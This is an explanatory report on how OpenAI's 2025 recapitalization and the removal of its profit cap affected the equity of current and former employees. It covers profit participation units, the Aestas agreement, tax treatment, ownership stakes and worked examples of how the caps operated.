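# Financial stakes of OpenAI employees and alumni in the company's for-profit conversion

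## What is OpenAI's for-profit conversion, and who owns the company now?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it opened a for-profit arm in which investors and employees could hold claims on future profits, up to a limit. On October 28, 2025, it replaced those claims with ordinary stock in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, which is now named the OpenAI Foundation. "For-profit conversion" usually refers to the whole process, from the first detailed plan in December 2024 to the October 2025 deal. OpenAI calls the last step a recapitalization, meaning a change in the kinds of claims people hold on a company.

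Employees held some of the claims that became stock, so they had a financial stake in the result. They also knew more than almost any outsider about how the company built and tested its systems and whether it was keeping its founding promises, which made them its best-informed potential critics. Some former employees asked state officials to block the plan, but far more said nothing in public. To judge whether money explains the difference, we first need to know what there was to own and who owned it.

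### Equity, vesting, valuation, dilution and tender offers

Equity is a share in a company's ownership or profits. Young technology companies pay staff partly in equity because it costs no cash today and gives employees a reason to want the company to grow. Employees earn their equity in portions by staying in the job, often over about four years, a process called vesting.

OpenAI is a private company, so it has no daily share price. Its valuation is the price per share that investors paid in its latest share sale, multiplied by the number of shares in existence. That valuation was $29 billion in early 2023, $157 billion in October 2024, $300 billion in April 2025, about $500 billion at the recapitalization and $852 billion in March 2026. These figures are based on what a few large investors paid for part of the company, and all the holders together could not have collected such sums by selling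 at once.

When a company raises money, it usually issues new shares, so everyone who already holds shares owns a smaller percentage. This is called dilution, and it doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. For example, a hypothetical employee who owned 0.001% of OpenAI in October 2025 would have had a stake worth about $5 million. In March 2026, investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new money, so their shares came to about a seventh of the company. Counting only that round, the employee's stake would fall to roughly 0.00086% but be worth about $7.3 million. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, has also been diluted. In a joint statement on the day of the recapitalization, OpenAI and Microsoft put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, compared with 32.5% without the effect of recent funding rounds.

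Staff at a private company cannot sell their holdings on a stock exchange. They mostly depend on tender offers, organized sales in which approved buyers purchase existing holdings from current and former staff at a set price. The money goes to the sellers, not the company. Smaller private sales also happen. Mascarenhas reported in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* that the Japanese investor SoftBank bought about $240 million in shares from a small group of current and former employees. OpenAI employees cannot turn their holdings into cash until there is a sale of some kind or a stock market listing, which chief executive Sam Altman has put off until 2027.

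### From nonprofit to stock company

The founders, among them Altman and Elon Musk, set up OpenAI in December 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level abilities across the board, would benefit all of humanity. OpenAI spent about $7 million on its first 52 employees in 2016. It paid its researchers less than the big technology companies did and gave them no stock options, so the first staff had no financial stake in its success. Some gave up a good deal of money to join. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, later said he had turned down offers of two to three times his market value.

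OpenAI received less in donations than its plans required. Backers had pledged $1 billion but had given only $133 million by 2021. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" partnership under the nonprofit so that it could take money from investors and pay employees in equity, as its competitors did. The partnership capped how much each holder could receive. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had invested, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year.

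The 2019 rules also limited conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not take part in certain votes. OpenAI thus accepted from the start that equity might bias a director's judgment. Employees, however, received equity as part of their pay.

In December 2024 the company proposed to turn the partnership into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the interests of shareholders. The plan would also remove the profit cap and release the business from the nonprofit's control. In exchange, the nonprofit would receive stock and spend the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as science and education.

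Opponents petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have powers to protect charitable assets. An open letter of April 2025, *Not For Private Gain*, gave the fullest version of their argument. Its signatories held that no amount of stock could make up for the loss of control, because the nonprofit's purpose was to steer the development of AGI, not to collect money for other good causes. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) report in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that former OpenAI employees were among the petitioners.

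On May 5, 2025, the company backed down on control, announcing that the nonprofit would continue to control the business and crediting talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). It still planned to remove the profit cap. In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. He wrote that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock." O'Brien and Beaty reported that Altman conceded a "fully normal company" might find it even easier to raise money, but said OpenAI did not want to be one.

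Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, declined in May to say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. OpenAI later said it would exceed $100 billion. When the deal closed on October 28, Taylor (2025) valued the stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Musk, who had left in 2018 and was suing the company, later asked the court to undo the restructuring. He lost in May 2026 because the jury found he had sued too late.

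### Control and profit

The phrase "for-profit conversion" covers two changes, one in who chooses the people in charge of OpenAI and one in who gets the money if the company succeeds. They happened at different times and in different ways.

| Stage | Who controls the business | Who receives the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's board | No private owners |
| Capped-profit partnership, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Investors and staff up to their caps, then the nonprofit |
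| Plan of December 2024 (abandoned in part) | The new PBC, free of the nonprofit | All stockholders, without a cap |
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation | All stockholders, without a cap |

This is why accounts of the same event can sound contradictory. On the day the deal closed, Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that OpenAI "finally has its for-profit structure," while Taylor stressed that the nonprofit "remains in control." Both were right, because Nolan was talking mainly about capital and Taylor about authority.

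The Foundation has strong authority on paper. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it alone holds special voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace directors at any time, even without a majority of the stock. The safety and security committee also remains a committee of the Foundation.

How much this matters in practice is open to doubt. At the closing, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee and attends company board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance, and it promised to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. But where the same people sit on both boards, the Foundation can check the company only if they are willing to overrule decisions they made as company directors. Legal power also proved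 insufficient in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and reinstated him five days later.

Public benefit corporation status constrains a company less than the name suggests. As O'Brien and Beaty explain, each company defines its own social good, and the definitions vary widely. Directors have wide latitude in balancing that purpose against profit, so much depends on who can replace them. This is the best argument that the fight over nonprofit control mattered.

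The conversion also changed how profits are shared. Under the 2019 terms, a first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, however large OpenAI became. The nonprofit was paid last, but it had no cap and could collect everything left after the others reached theirs. Since October 2025, every holder has owned the same type of stock, and every share gains equally as the company's value rises. The Foundation gave up its claim on everything above the caps and became one large stockholder among others. This change affected employees' wealth more directly than any other part of the conversion, and it went through unchanged despite the opponents' victory in May 2025.

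Control can still affect an employee's finances. A board that took the mission seriously could delay a profitable product or turn down investors' money, and the stock might lose value. But a person could sincerely want the nonprofit to stay in charge and also be glad to see the cap removed, so support for one change is poor evidence of an opinion about the other.

### Who owns OpenAI

According to OpenAI, the Foundation held 26% of the company at the October closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors together held 47%. The March 2026 funding round has since diluted all of these holders. The later percentages below are estimates, but they are close to what the October figures should become after a round of that size.

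| Holder | October 2025 | Value at about $500 billion | After March 2026 (estimate) | Value at $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22.5% | $192 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | 23.3% | $199 billion |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | 54.2% | $462 billion |

The last row grew because it includes the new investors who bought shares in March. Their arrival has most likely reduced employees' percentage of the company, while the value of the employees' stake rose.

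The Foundation ended 2025 with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a *New York Times* report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had begun that year with about $14 million on hand. The comparison is a little misleading because the nonprofit already had a claim on profits above the caps, although it could not have spent that claim.

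Besides its stock, the Foundation holds a warrant, a contractual right to receive additional equity in the future. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive a significant amount of additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the amount will increase the further the price is above that threshold. The warrant doesn't dilute other shareholders today, but if OpenAI issues new shares to fulfill it, every other holder's percentage will fall, including those of staff.

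No reliable public figure exists for the stake held by current and former employees alone, because OpenAI reports it only in combination with investors' stakes. In spring 2026 a table circulated online that purported to list the owners one by one, and The VC Corner's *OpenAI's Cap Table Just Leaked. Here's What's Actually Inside* (2026) presented it as a leak. The newsletter also quotes the table's own label, which describes it as estimated, reconstructed and "not an official disclosure," so the table cannot settle the matter. Even the stakes of the big corporate investors are hard to work out. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, warns that his own numbers are imperfect after so many funding rounds and types of instrument. Staff holdings are harder still to estimate, because thousands of people received grants at different dates and some have since sold.

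Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025 at $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees, about six times the inflation-adjusted figure for Google when it went public. That comes to about $6 billion in total, or a little over 1% of the company at its October 2025 valuation. The total leaves out stock that staff had accumulated in earlier years and everything that former employees still held. A few very large awards to sought-after researchers could also pull the average well above what a typical employee received.

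## What were profit participation units?

Until October 2025, OpenAI's staff received equity as profit participation units (PPUs) rather than ordinary stock. Each PPU was a claim on a share of OpenAI's future profits, up to a cap. In an early 2023 report on a sale of staff holdings, Victor and Woo of The Information called them "essentially, rights to future OpenAI profits." OpenAI had no profits then and no duty to pay any out, but investors still bought units from staff at a price that valued the company at roughly $27 billion. In practice, a PPU was worth whatever an approved buyer would pay for it, and OpenAI decided when staff could sell.

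### The terms of 2019

When OpenAI created the capped-profit partnership in March 2019, it employed around 100 people. Under the announced terms (OpenAI, 2019), employees became limited partners, like investors.

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap on returns in advance with each limited partner. The only figure it announced in 2019 was the limit for first-round investors, 100 times their investment, and it expected later investors to get lower multiples. It did not publish the caps that applied to staff. The investors' multiple does not apply directly to employees, because they paid nothing for their units. A cap on those units needed another starting point, such as a unit's estimated value on the day of the grant.

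Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that put OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, ahead of their own returns, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." OpenAI printed this warning in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork. As an example, it said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors then received little or nothing. Directors with a financial stake were barred from certain votes, including those on payouts, so the people deciding whether a PPU paid out would gain nothing from it themselves.

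An employee who signed these papers could hardly claim later that OpenAI had promised to maximize the value of the units. But the warning covered only sacrifices for the mission, not the possibility that OpenAI might cancel employees' units for other reasons. That possibility became the subject of a public dispute in 2024.

### Aestas and the life of a unit

The units were interests in Aestas, LLC, a Delaware company that OpenAI used to hold and manage its equity. Outsiders know its rules mainly from a leaked agreement dated April 10, 2023, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which Vox published in May 2024. Business Insider reported that the agreement carried Altman's signature. He signed on behalf of Aestas's manager, an OpenAI company called OpenAI GP. OpenAI GP also signed for the members as their legal representative, so the holders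 did not each have to sign the new terms.

The first page repeats the 2019 warning more bluntly, stating that the company "may never make a profit" and could reinvest all of its cash in research without owing holders anything. A unit therefore produced no income by itself. A holder could receive money only if OpenAI distributed profits or approved a sale of the unit to somebody else.

Each grant vested over four years. A quarter of the units vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly installments over the next three years. Each later grant had its own four-year schedule, so a long-serving employee might have several grants vesting at once. OpenAI could also agree on a different schedule with any individual.

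After their units vested, holders still needed the company's consent to transfer any part of their interest, even indirectly, and they could not freely pledge units as security for a loan. The agreement also barred any transfer that would give Aestas more than 2,000 holders of record, because US securities law can require a private company above that number to publish regular financial reports.

When employees left, Aestas could remove them as members, which cancelled their unvested units. They could keep their vested units if they signed a release of legal claims, a condition that later caused much of the trouble over staff equity. Former employees kept their right to any payouts but had no vote and no right to see the company's books. Once a year, they could hire an accounting firm at their own expense to check whether they had received everything due to them, but the firm could tell them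 only the result.

### PPUs, stock options and restricted stock units

Most technology companies pay staff in stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once the employee meets certain conditions. Sherwood News compared PPUs to profits interests, a form of equity that partnerships use to give workers part of their future gains. Press reports often did not clearly distinguish PPUs from stock awards. Fortune (2024), for example, called OpenAI's staff holdings restricted stock units almost a year before the company had ordinary stock to give employees.

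The entries below for options and RSUs describe common practice at private American companies. Individual contracts vary.

| | PPU | Stock option | RSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price the employee pays | Nothing | The price fixed at grant | Nothing |
| Tax | Usually none at grant, then capital gains tax on sale | Depends on the type; often income tax on the gain at purchase | Income tax on the full value when shares arrive |
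| Voting | None for former staff; OpenAI GP managed Aestas | None until the employee buys the shares | None until shares arrive |
| Transfer | Only with the company's consent | Employees usually cannot sell the option, and the company restricts sales of the shares | Employees usually cannot sell the unit, and the company restricts sales of the shares |
| On leaving | Unvested units end; vested units stay, subject to a release | Unvested options end; the employee often has about three months to buy vested shares | Unvested units end; vested units may wait for a sale or listing |

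PPUs spared holders two costs that stock options can impose. Someone who leaves a private company with valuable options may have to find a large sum within months to buy the shares, and may owe tax on them before there is any way to sell. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026) explains that PPU holders did not have to exercise anything to realize value, and that they typically paid capital gains tax when they sold.

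PPUs gave employees much less control than stock options. An employee who exercises an option becomes a stockholder, and corporate law gives stockholders some rights regardless of the company's wishes, including a right to inspect certain records for a proper purpose. A PPU holder's rights came almost entirely from the Aestas agreement, which OpenAI had drafted.

### Why staff told the tax authorities that their grants were worth $0

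In CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars*, former employees said that each time they received units, they had to send the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a document stating that the grant had a fair market value of $0. CNBC saw a copy of the document.

This description fits an 83(b) election, named after a section of the US tax code. The IRS normally taxes property received for work when it vests, at its value on that day. If that rule had applied to PPUs, staff might have owed tax every month on units that were rising in price and that they could not sell. The election lets a person choose, within 30 days of the grant, to pay tax on the property's value at the time of the grant instead.

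A claim on future profits can legitimately have a reported value of zero when it is granted. The usual test is to imagine that the company sold all its assets that day, paid its debts and closed. The older holders would divide what was left, and the new holder would get nothing because no profits had arisen since the grant. An employee could therefore report $0, owe no tax that year and pay capital gains tax on the increase years later. The $0 wasn't an estimate of what an investor would offer for the unit.

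The same tax rules may explain why OpenAI made staff wait before selling PPUs. The favorable treatment in IRS guidance does not apply if someone sells a profits interest within two years of receiving it. OpenAI allowed only holdings more than two years old into its late-2024 sale, according to Fortune, and staff had to meet a two-year requirement again in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI may have had other reasons too, such as retaining staff.

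In the spring of 2024, former employees who were reading the Aestas agreement closely began to worry about their government filings, in which they had repeatedly reported the fair market value of their interests as zero. The agreement allowed the company to buy out a former employee at any time, "in its sole and absolute discretion," for cash equal to that value. The former employees asked OpenAI whether they could lose their interests without being paid. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell it back at $0.

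A forced sale at exactly $0 was unlikely. A value reported on the day of a grant does not fix the value several years later, and under the agreement, property distributed to members was valued at the time of distribution. Investors had also been paying for the units. Worrying about one was still reasonable, because the units had no public price and former staff had no right to inspect the accounts. An employee who disagreed with the company's figure would have had difficulty proving a better one.

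### A worked example

Suppose an engineer received 4,800 PPUs on January 1, 2022. This example uses the standard vesting schedule from the 2023 agreement, and its last price, $210, is what Fortune reported for the late-2024 sale. The grant size and earlier prices are invented. The example assumes that the engineer's gain stayed below any cap and that buyers paid the full price for each unit.

| Date | Units vested | Price per unit | Paper value of vested units |
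|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2022 | 0 | $50 | $0 |
| January 1, 2023 | 1,200 | $65 | $78,000 |
| January 1, 2024 | 2,400 | $115 | $276,000 |
| December 1, 2024 | 3,500 | $210 | $735,000 |

The engineer paid nothing for the grant and reported its value to the IRS as $0. By December 2024 the vested units were worth $735,000 on paper, and the 1,300 unvested units would add $273,000 if the engineer stayed for the remaining 13 months.

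None of this was cash, and the engineer could not sell units through a broker or to a friend, or demand a share of OpenAI's revenue. The engineer could sell some of the vested units to approved buyers at the set price, but only when OpenAI held a sale and only if eligible. If the price had fallen back to $50 before the next sale, the vested units would have been worth $175,000.

Suppose the engineer sold 1,000 units for $210,000. With a starting value of zero, the whole amount would count as gain, and the tax at the top federal rate for long-term capital gains, 20%, would be $42,000. If the same money had come from RSUs, it would have counted as wages, and the tax at the top rate of 37% would have been $77,700. The engineer would therefore have kept about $35,700 more with PPUs. These figures leave out surtaxes and state tax, though California taxes both kinds of income at the same rates.

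If the engineer resigned the next day, they would lose the 1,300 unvested units. They would keep the remaining 2,500 vested units if they signed the release, but any later sale would again depend on OpenAI.

### The exchange for stock

At the recapitalization, the PPUs became common stock in OpenAI Group PBC. The company's shares are not all identical, although OpenAI describes all holders as owning "the same type of traditional stock." According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the company's certificate of incorporation permits it to issue about 17.9 billion shares of common stock and 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock in several series. Preferred stockholders are usually paid before common stockholders if a company is sold or wound up. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) also shows a separate Class N common stock,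 whose rights the company cannot single out for harmful changes. These differences could matter a good deal to employees if OpenAI failed, but would matter little if it kept growing.

OpenAI's public account of the exchange does not include the number of shares that staff received for each unit. A price of $210 per unit and a valuation of $157 billion in late 2024 imply about 750 million units and equivalent claims, while the new company can issue more than 23 billion shares. Companies often authorize more shares than they issue, but a gap of about 30 times suggests that each old unit became many new shares. The ratio would not have made anyone richer, since the value of a stake depends on the percentage of the company it represents. It is harder to tell how OpenAI treated employees who held the same number of units under different caps. Exchanging their units at the same rate would have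 favored those with lower caps, who had more to gain from the caps' removal.

The public account does not cover vesting or tax either. Financial advisers who market to OpenAI staff provide some clues. Aspiriant tells employees with equity from before the recapitalization to expect a capital gain when they sell, which suggests that the exchange preserved the main tax advantage of PPUs. Mercer Advisors' *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation Planning* is more cautious and offers to determine whether a client's "PPU history" qualifies for long-term rates. Both sources are sales material, though the firms have a reason to get such details right.

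Newer grants are often RSUs. Mercer Advisors describes these as "double-trigger" units, which normally deliver shares only after the employee has worked for the required time and the company has also gone public or arranged a sale. The employee then owes income tax on the full value of the shares and, according to Aspiriant, often has to sell some of them at once to cover it. So two colleagues with the same number of shares can keep quite different amounts, depending on whether their grants date from before or after the change.

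OpenAI has also shortened the time new staff wait for their equity to start vesting. At American startups, employees typically receive the first 25% of a grant after a full year, and those who leave sooner get nothing (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). OpenAI cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end it. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before any equity vested. Competition for researchers surely played a part too, since Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer.

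PPU holders had agreed that the Charter would always take precedence over their returns, but the mission's priority is now narrower. According to the California Department of Justice memorandum, the certificate requires the board of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security questions. On other business matters, directors may weigh stockholders' interests along with the mission. Employees' claim is therefore less conditional than before, although a safety decision could still lower the value of their stock.

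Several of the terms that matter most to staff remain private, including the old caps, the exchange ratio and the wording of individual grants. Some may become public if OpenAI lists its shares. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had confidentially submitted a registration statement to US regulators in June 2026. Before selling shares to the public, OpenAI would have to publish a version describing its stock and equity pay.

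## What did removing the profit cap do to staff holdings?

Removing the profit cap may have been worth nothing to some employees and more than half the value of their holdings to others. The gain depended on when they received their units, what limit their agreements set and how large OpenAI eventually becomes. OpenAI did not publish the limits for staff, so outsiders cannot calculate the gain for any particular employee. They can still work out which kinds of employees stood to gain most, and what the nonprofit had to give up to make those gains possible.

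### How a cap works

Four quantities determine what a holder receives:

- *s* is the holder's share of the money OpenAI pays out to everyone with a claim on it.
- *D* is the total that OpenAI ever pays out.
- *B* is the starting value of the holding, for instance its estimated value on the day of the grant.
- *m* is the multiple in the holder's agreement.

A capped holder receives the smaller of *s* × *D* and *m* × *B*. An uncapped holder receives *s* × *D*.

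Suppose someone received 0.001% of OpenAI when the company was worth $3 billion. The stake would have been worth $30,000, and a cap of 100 times that value would limit the payout to $3 million. If OpenAI later distributed $500 billion in total, the holder would get $5 million without the cap. With the cap, they would get $3 million and the nonprofit would get the other $2 million. If OpenAI distributed only $200 billion, the holder would get $2 million with or without the cap.

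Nobody knows *D* yet, because OpenAI could go on paying out profits for decades. The company's valuation can stand in for it, since a valuation is roughly what investors think all those future payments are worth today. The substitute is imperfect because, before October 2025, buyers were pricing claims that still had caps.

### Early and late employees

An employee who received units with a starting value of $10,000 when OpenAI was worth $3 billion would, before dilution, hold units worth 284 times that amount at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. The $3 billion is an assumption about the partnership's first years, not a reported price. For a second employee who received the same amount in early 2023, when OpenAI was worth $29 billion, the multiple would be about 29, also before dilution. The table adds a third employee, who received the same amount in October 2024.

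| OpenAI's value at the grant | Growth to $852 billion | Payout with a 10-times cap | Payout with a 100-times cap | Payout with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion (assumed) | 284 times | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,840,000 |
| $29 billion | 29 times | $100,000 | $294,000 | $294,000 |
| $157 billion | 5.4 times | $54,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 |

If the cap was 100 times, removing it would have brought the earliest employee $1.84 million and the other two nothing so far. But that was the limit for the first investors, and there is little reason to think that staff had the same one. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was by then in single digits, apparently referring to new investments. Levels.fyi, which collects data on technology pay, wrote that staff units could grow to at most ten times their original value, so a $2 million grant could yield at most $20 million. OpenAI has not published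 a figure confirming this.

If staff had a fixed cap of ten times, an employee who joined when OpenAI was valued at $29 billion would have reached it when the valuation passed $290 billion in about April 2025, a month before the company announced that it would drop the capped structure. Nearly everyone with older grants would have reached their limit too.

Dilution lowers all of these multiples. OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 and the March 2026 round together would have cut an existing holder's percentage by about a quarter, reducing the 29-fold gain to about 22-fold. The earliest employee's gain would fall to 100-fold if dilution removed about 65% of the original percentage. That is possible after seven years of heavy fundraising, so even some of the first staff might have ended up close to a 100-fold cap rather than far above it.

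More recent prices support the opposite conclusion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, put the company's value in November at about 43 times the early 2023 figure, again without accounting for dilution.

A low cap would also have left employees whose units had reached it with no financial interest in further growth. They would have had good reason to sell as soon as the rules allowed, and a delayed product or a public scandal would not have reduced their payout as long as OpenAI's value stayed well above the level at which they hit the cap. Removing the cap would have given them a stake in growth again. So if staff caps were low, the conversion strengthened the financial incentive to stay silent most among the longest-serving employees, who also knew the most about the company's early promises.

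### The 20% annual rise

OpenAI may already have been phasing out the cap. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the first investors' 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year, starting in 2025. OpenAI did not mention the change in its public descriptions of its structure.

A cap that rises 20% a year doubles in about 3.8 years. A limit of 100 times becomes roughly 250 times after five years, 620 times after ten and 3,800 times after twenty. An investor who bought in at a $29 billion valuation would reach the twenty-year limit only if OpenAI were worth about $111 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

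If the rule covered staff as well, which no public document shows, abolishing the cap was worth less to them than the table suggests, because the cap would otherwise have kept rising. For the employee who joined at $29 billion, a limit that started at ten times would have reached 14.4 times after two annual increases, or $144,000, compared with $294,000 without a cap. If OpenAI's value then grew by 10% a year while the limit grew by 20%, the limit would catch up in about eight years. An employee who could wait that long would have lost nothing to the cap, but one who needed to sell in 2026 would have given up about half.

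The cap would never catch up if OpenAI kept growing by more than 20% a year. OpenAI has easily exceeded that rate in recent years, but no company can do so indefinitely, and US stocks as a whole have historically returned about 10% a year. The rising cap therefore mattered mainly to people who expected very fast growth or wanted their money soon, and many employees did both.

The rule also weakens a public assurance. According to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), the open letter against the restructuring, Altman testified to Congress in May 2023 that profit for investors and employees "is capped by binding legal commitments." A cap that doubles every four years can still be legally binding, but it leaves much less for the nonprofit than a listener would have assumed.

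### Why a distant cap lowers today's price

An employee with a 100-times cap had reason to care about the limit even if their units had grown only 29 times. The price of a holding reflects all its possible outcomes, and much of the value of a fast-growing company comes from a small chance of enormous success, in which case the cap could limit the employee's gains.

Suppose the $10,000 grant from early 2023 has three possible futures. There is a 60% chance that it ends up worth nothing, a 30% chance that it pays $200,000 and a 10% chance that it pays $2.4 million. Its average payout is $300,000, close to the value in the table. With a limit of $1 million, the best outcome pays $1 million instead of $2.4 million, and the average falls to $160,000. The cap comes into play only one time in ten but removes almost half the value. (The example ignores the discount that buyers would apply for risk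 and for the wait.)

The missing $140,000 did not disappear. It was the value of the nonprofit's claim on that one grant.

This also helps explain why investors pressed OpenAI to remove limits it was not yet close to reaching. The open letter cites reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on removing the cap. Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that every investor's cash flows had been capped "until recently," which suggests that some newcomers had already negotiated better terms. Employees received their units through their jobs and could not bargain in the same way.

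### Growth, the missing ceiling and new money

Staff holdings rose in value partly because removing the cap lifted the limit on their returns. OpenAI's business also grew, and the new structure made it easier to raise money and perhaps to list the shares, but neither was a direct effect of removing the cap.

The share of an employee's gain that came from removing the profit cap depends almost entirely on the cap's multiple, which is unknown. The employee who joined when OpenAI was valued at $29 billion had gained $284,000 on paper by March 2026. With a fixed 100-times cap, the company's growth would account for the entire gain at the March 2026 valuation. With a fixed ten-times cap, growth would account for $90,000 and the cap's removal for $194,000.

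Share prices do not show how much removing the cap changed the value of staff holdings, because investors expected the change long before it happened. Fortune (2024) reported in September 2024 that Altman had told staff OpenAI would become a more traditional for-profit company. The $157 billion valuation came a month later, so it may already have included some hope that the caps would be removed. The price also did not visibly jump when the deal closed. Buyers in a staff share sale earlier in October 2025 had paid a price that implied a value of about $500 billion, the same figure OpenAI used at the recapitalization.

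After the cap was removed, staff holdings gained value mostly because of the company's growth, along with investors' enthusiasm for AI. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Existing shares had thus gained about 46% in four months. Removing the cap cannot have directly caused that rise, but it allowed employees who had low caps to receive the gain in full.

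Fundraising is harder to separate from growth because OpenAI spends so much of what it raises on computing power. SoftBank had made $22.5 billion of its investment contingent on the completion of the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Losing that sum would have hurt every holder, including those whose caps were too high to limit their returns. Altman said in May 2025 that better access to capital would also make it easier to pursue mergers and acquisitions "and other normal things companies would do" (Fortune, 2025).

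New money doesn't by itself make existing holders richer, since the investors receive shares in return. Employees gain only if OpenAI earns more with the money than the new shares cost them, or if the company would have been in trouble without the money. In 2025 the risk of such trouble was serious enough that OpenAI made substantial concessions. Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati judged in *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* that leaving the nonprofit in control looked like a smart business choice because it avoided a long conflict with Delaware's attorney general.

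A single type of common stock is also easier to sell than thousands of claims with different limits, because buyers no longer have to ask how close each unit is to its cap. A stock exchange could hardly have listed the old units, since their value depended on who had first received them. But staff have not yet gained from a listing, and The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reported that OpenAI was in early talks for another private round instead.

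Staff also gave something up for these benefits, because the nonprofit, which had been last in line for payment, now held 26% of the stock, leaving 74% for everyone else. If that 26% came out of all the other holdings in equal proportion, an employee lost about a quarter of any payout below the old cap but gained a share of everything above it. Their payout rose only if their original share, without the cap, would have been worth more than about 1.35 times the cap.

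This may have been a good deal for recent hires, even though they were far below any likely limit. In the example with three possible futures, 74% of the uncapped $300,000 is $222,000, compared with the $160,000 that the capped claim was worth on average. Employees who thought OpenAI had a real chance of becoming the most valuable company in the world had more reason to accept than those who mainly hoped it would survive.

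### What the nonprofit gave up

Critics saw the removal of the caps as a transfer of value from a charity to private owners, including employees, while OpenAI described it as a fair exchange.

*Not for Private Gain* warned that lifting the caps "may constitute a massive reallocation of wealth" from humanity to shareholders. The letter relied largely on OpenAI's own statements. When the company created the cap in 2019, it expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Altman said the following year that AGI might capture an almost unlimited share of all future value, and that it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have it. The cap was supposed to reconcile public benefit with rewards for employees, and the founders had intended both. In a 2015 email that the letter quotes, Altman suggested that the technology should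 belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the people working on it got "startup-like compensation if it works."

OpenAI responds by pointing to the $130 billion in stock and the warrant that the nonprofit received. It says that independent financial advisers assisted the Foundation's board and that the board approved the terms unanimously. In a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI published, Altman also wrote that the change was "not a sale" and argued that the cap no longer suited a field with many strong companies.

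In a simple model of the exchange, *K* is the total of everyone's caps. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would receive nothing until OpenAI had paid out *K*, and everything after that. Under the new terms, it receives 26% from the first dollar, leaving aside dilution and the warrant. The table assumes *K* was $1 trillion, an invented figure, since OpenAI has not published the real one.

| Total paid out by OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
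|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with stock than under the profit cap if OpenAI is a moderate success, but much worse if it is an extraordinary one. The critics were right about the extraordinary case, which is also the case the cap was for. If OpenAI's 2019 expectation came true and it produced 100 times what it owed investors and staff, the nonprofit would have received 99% of the total under the old terms.

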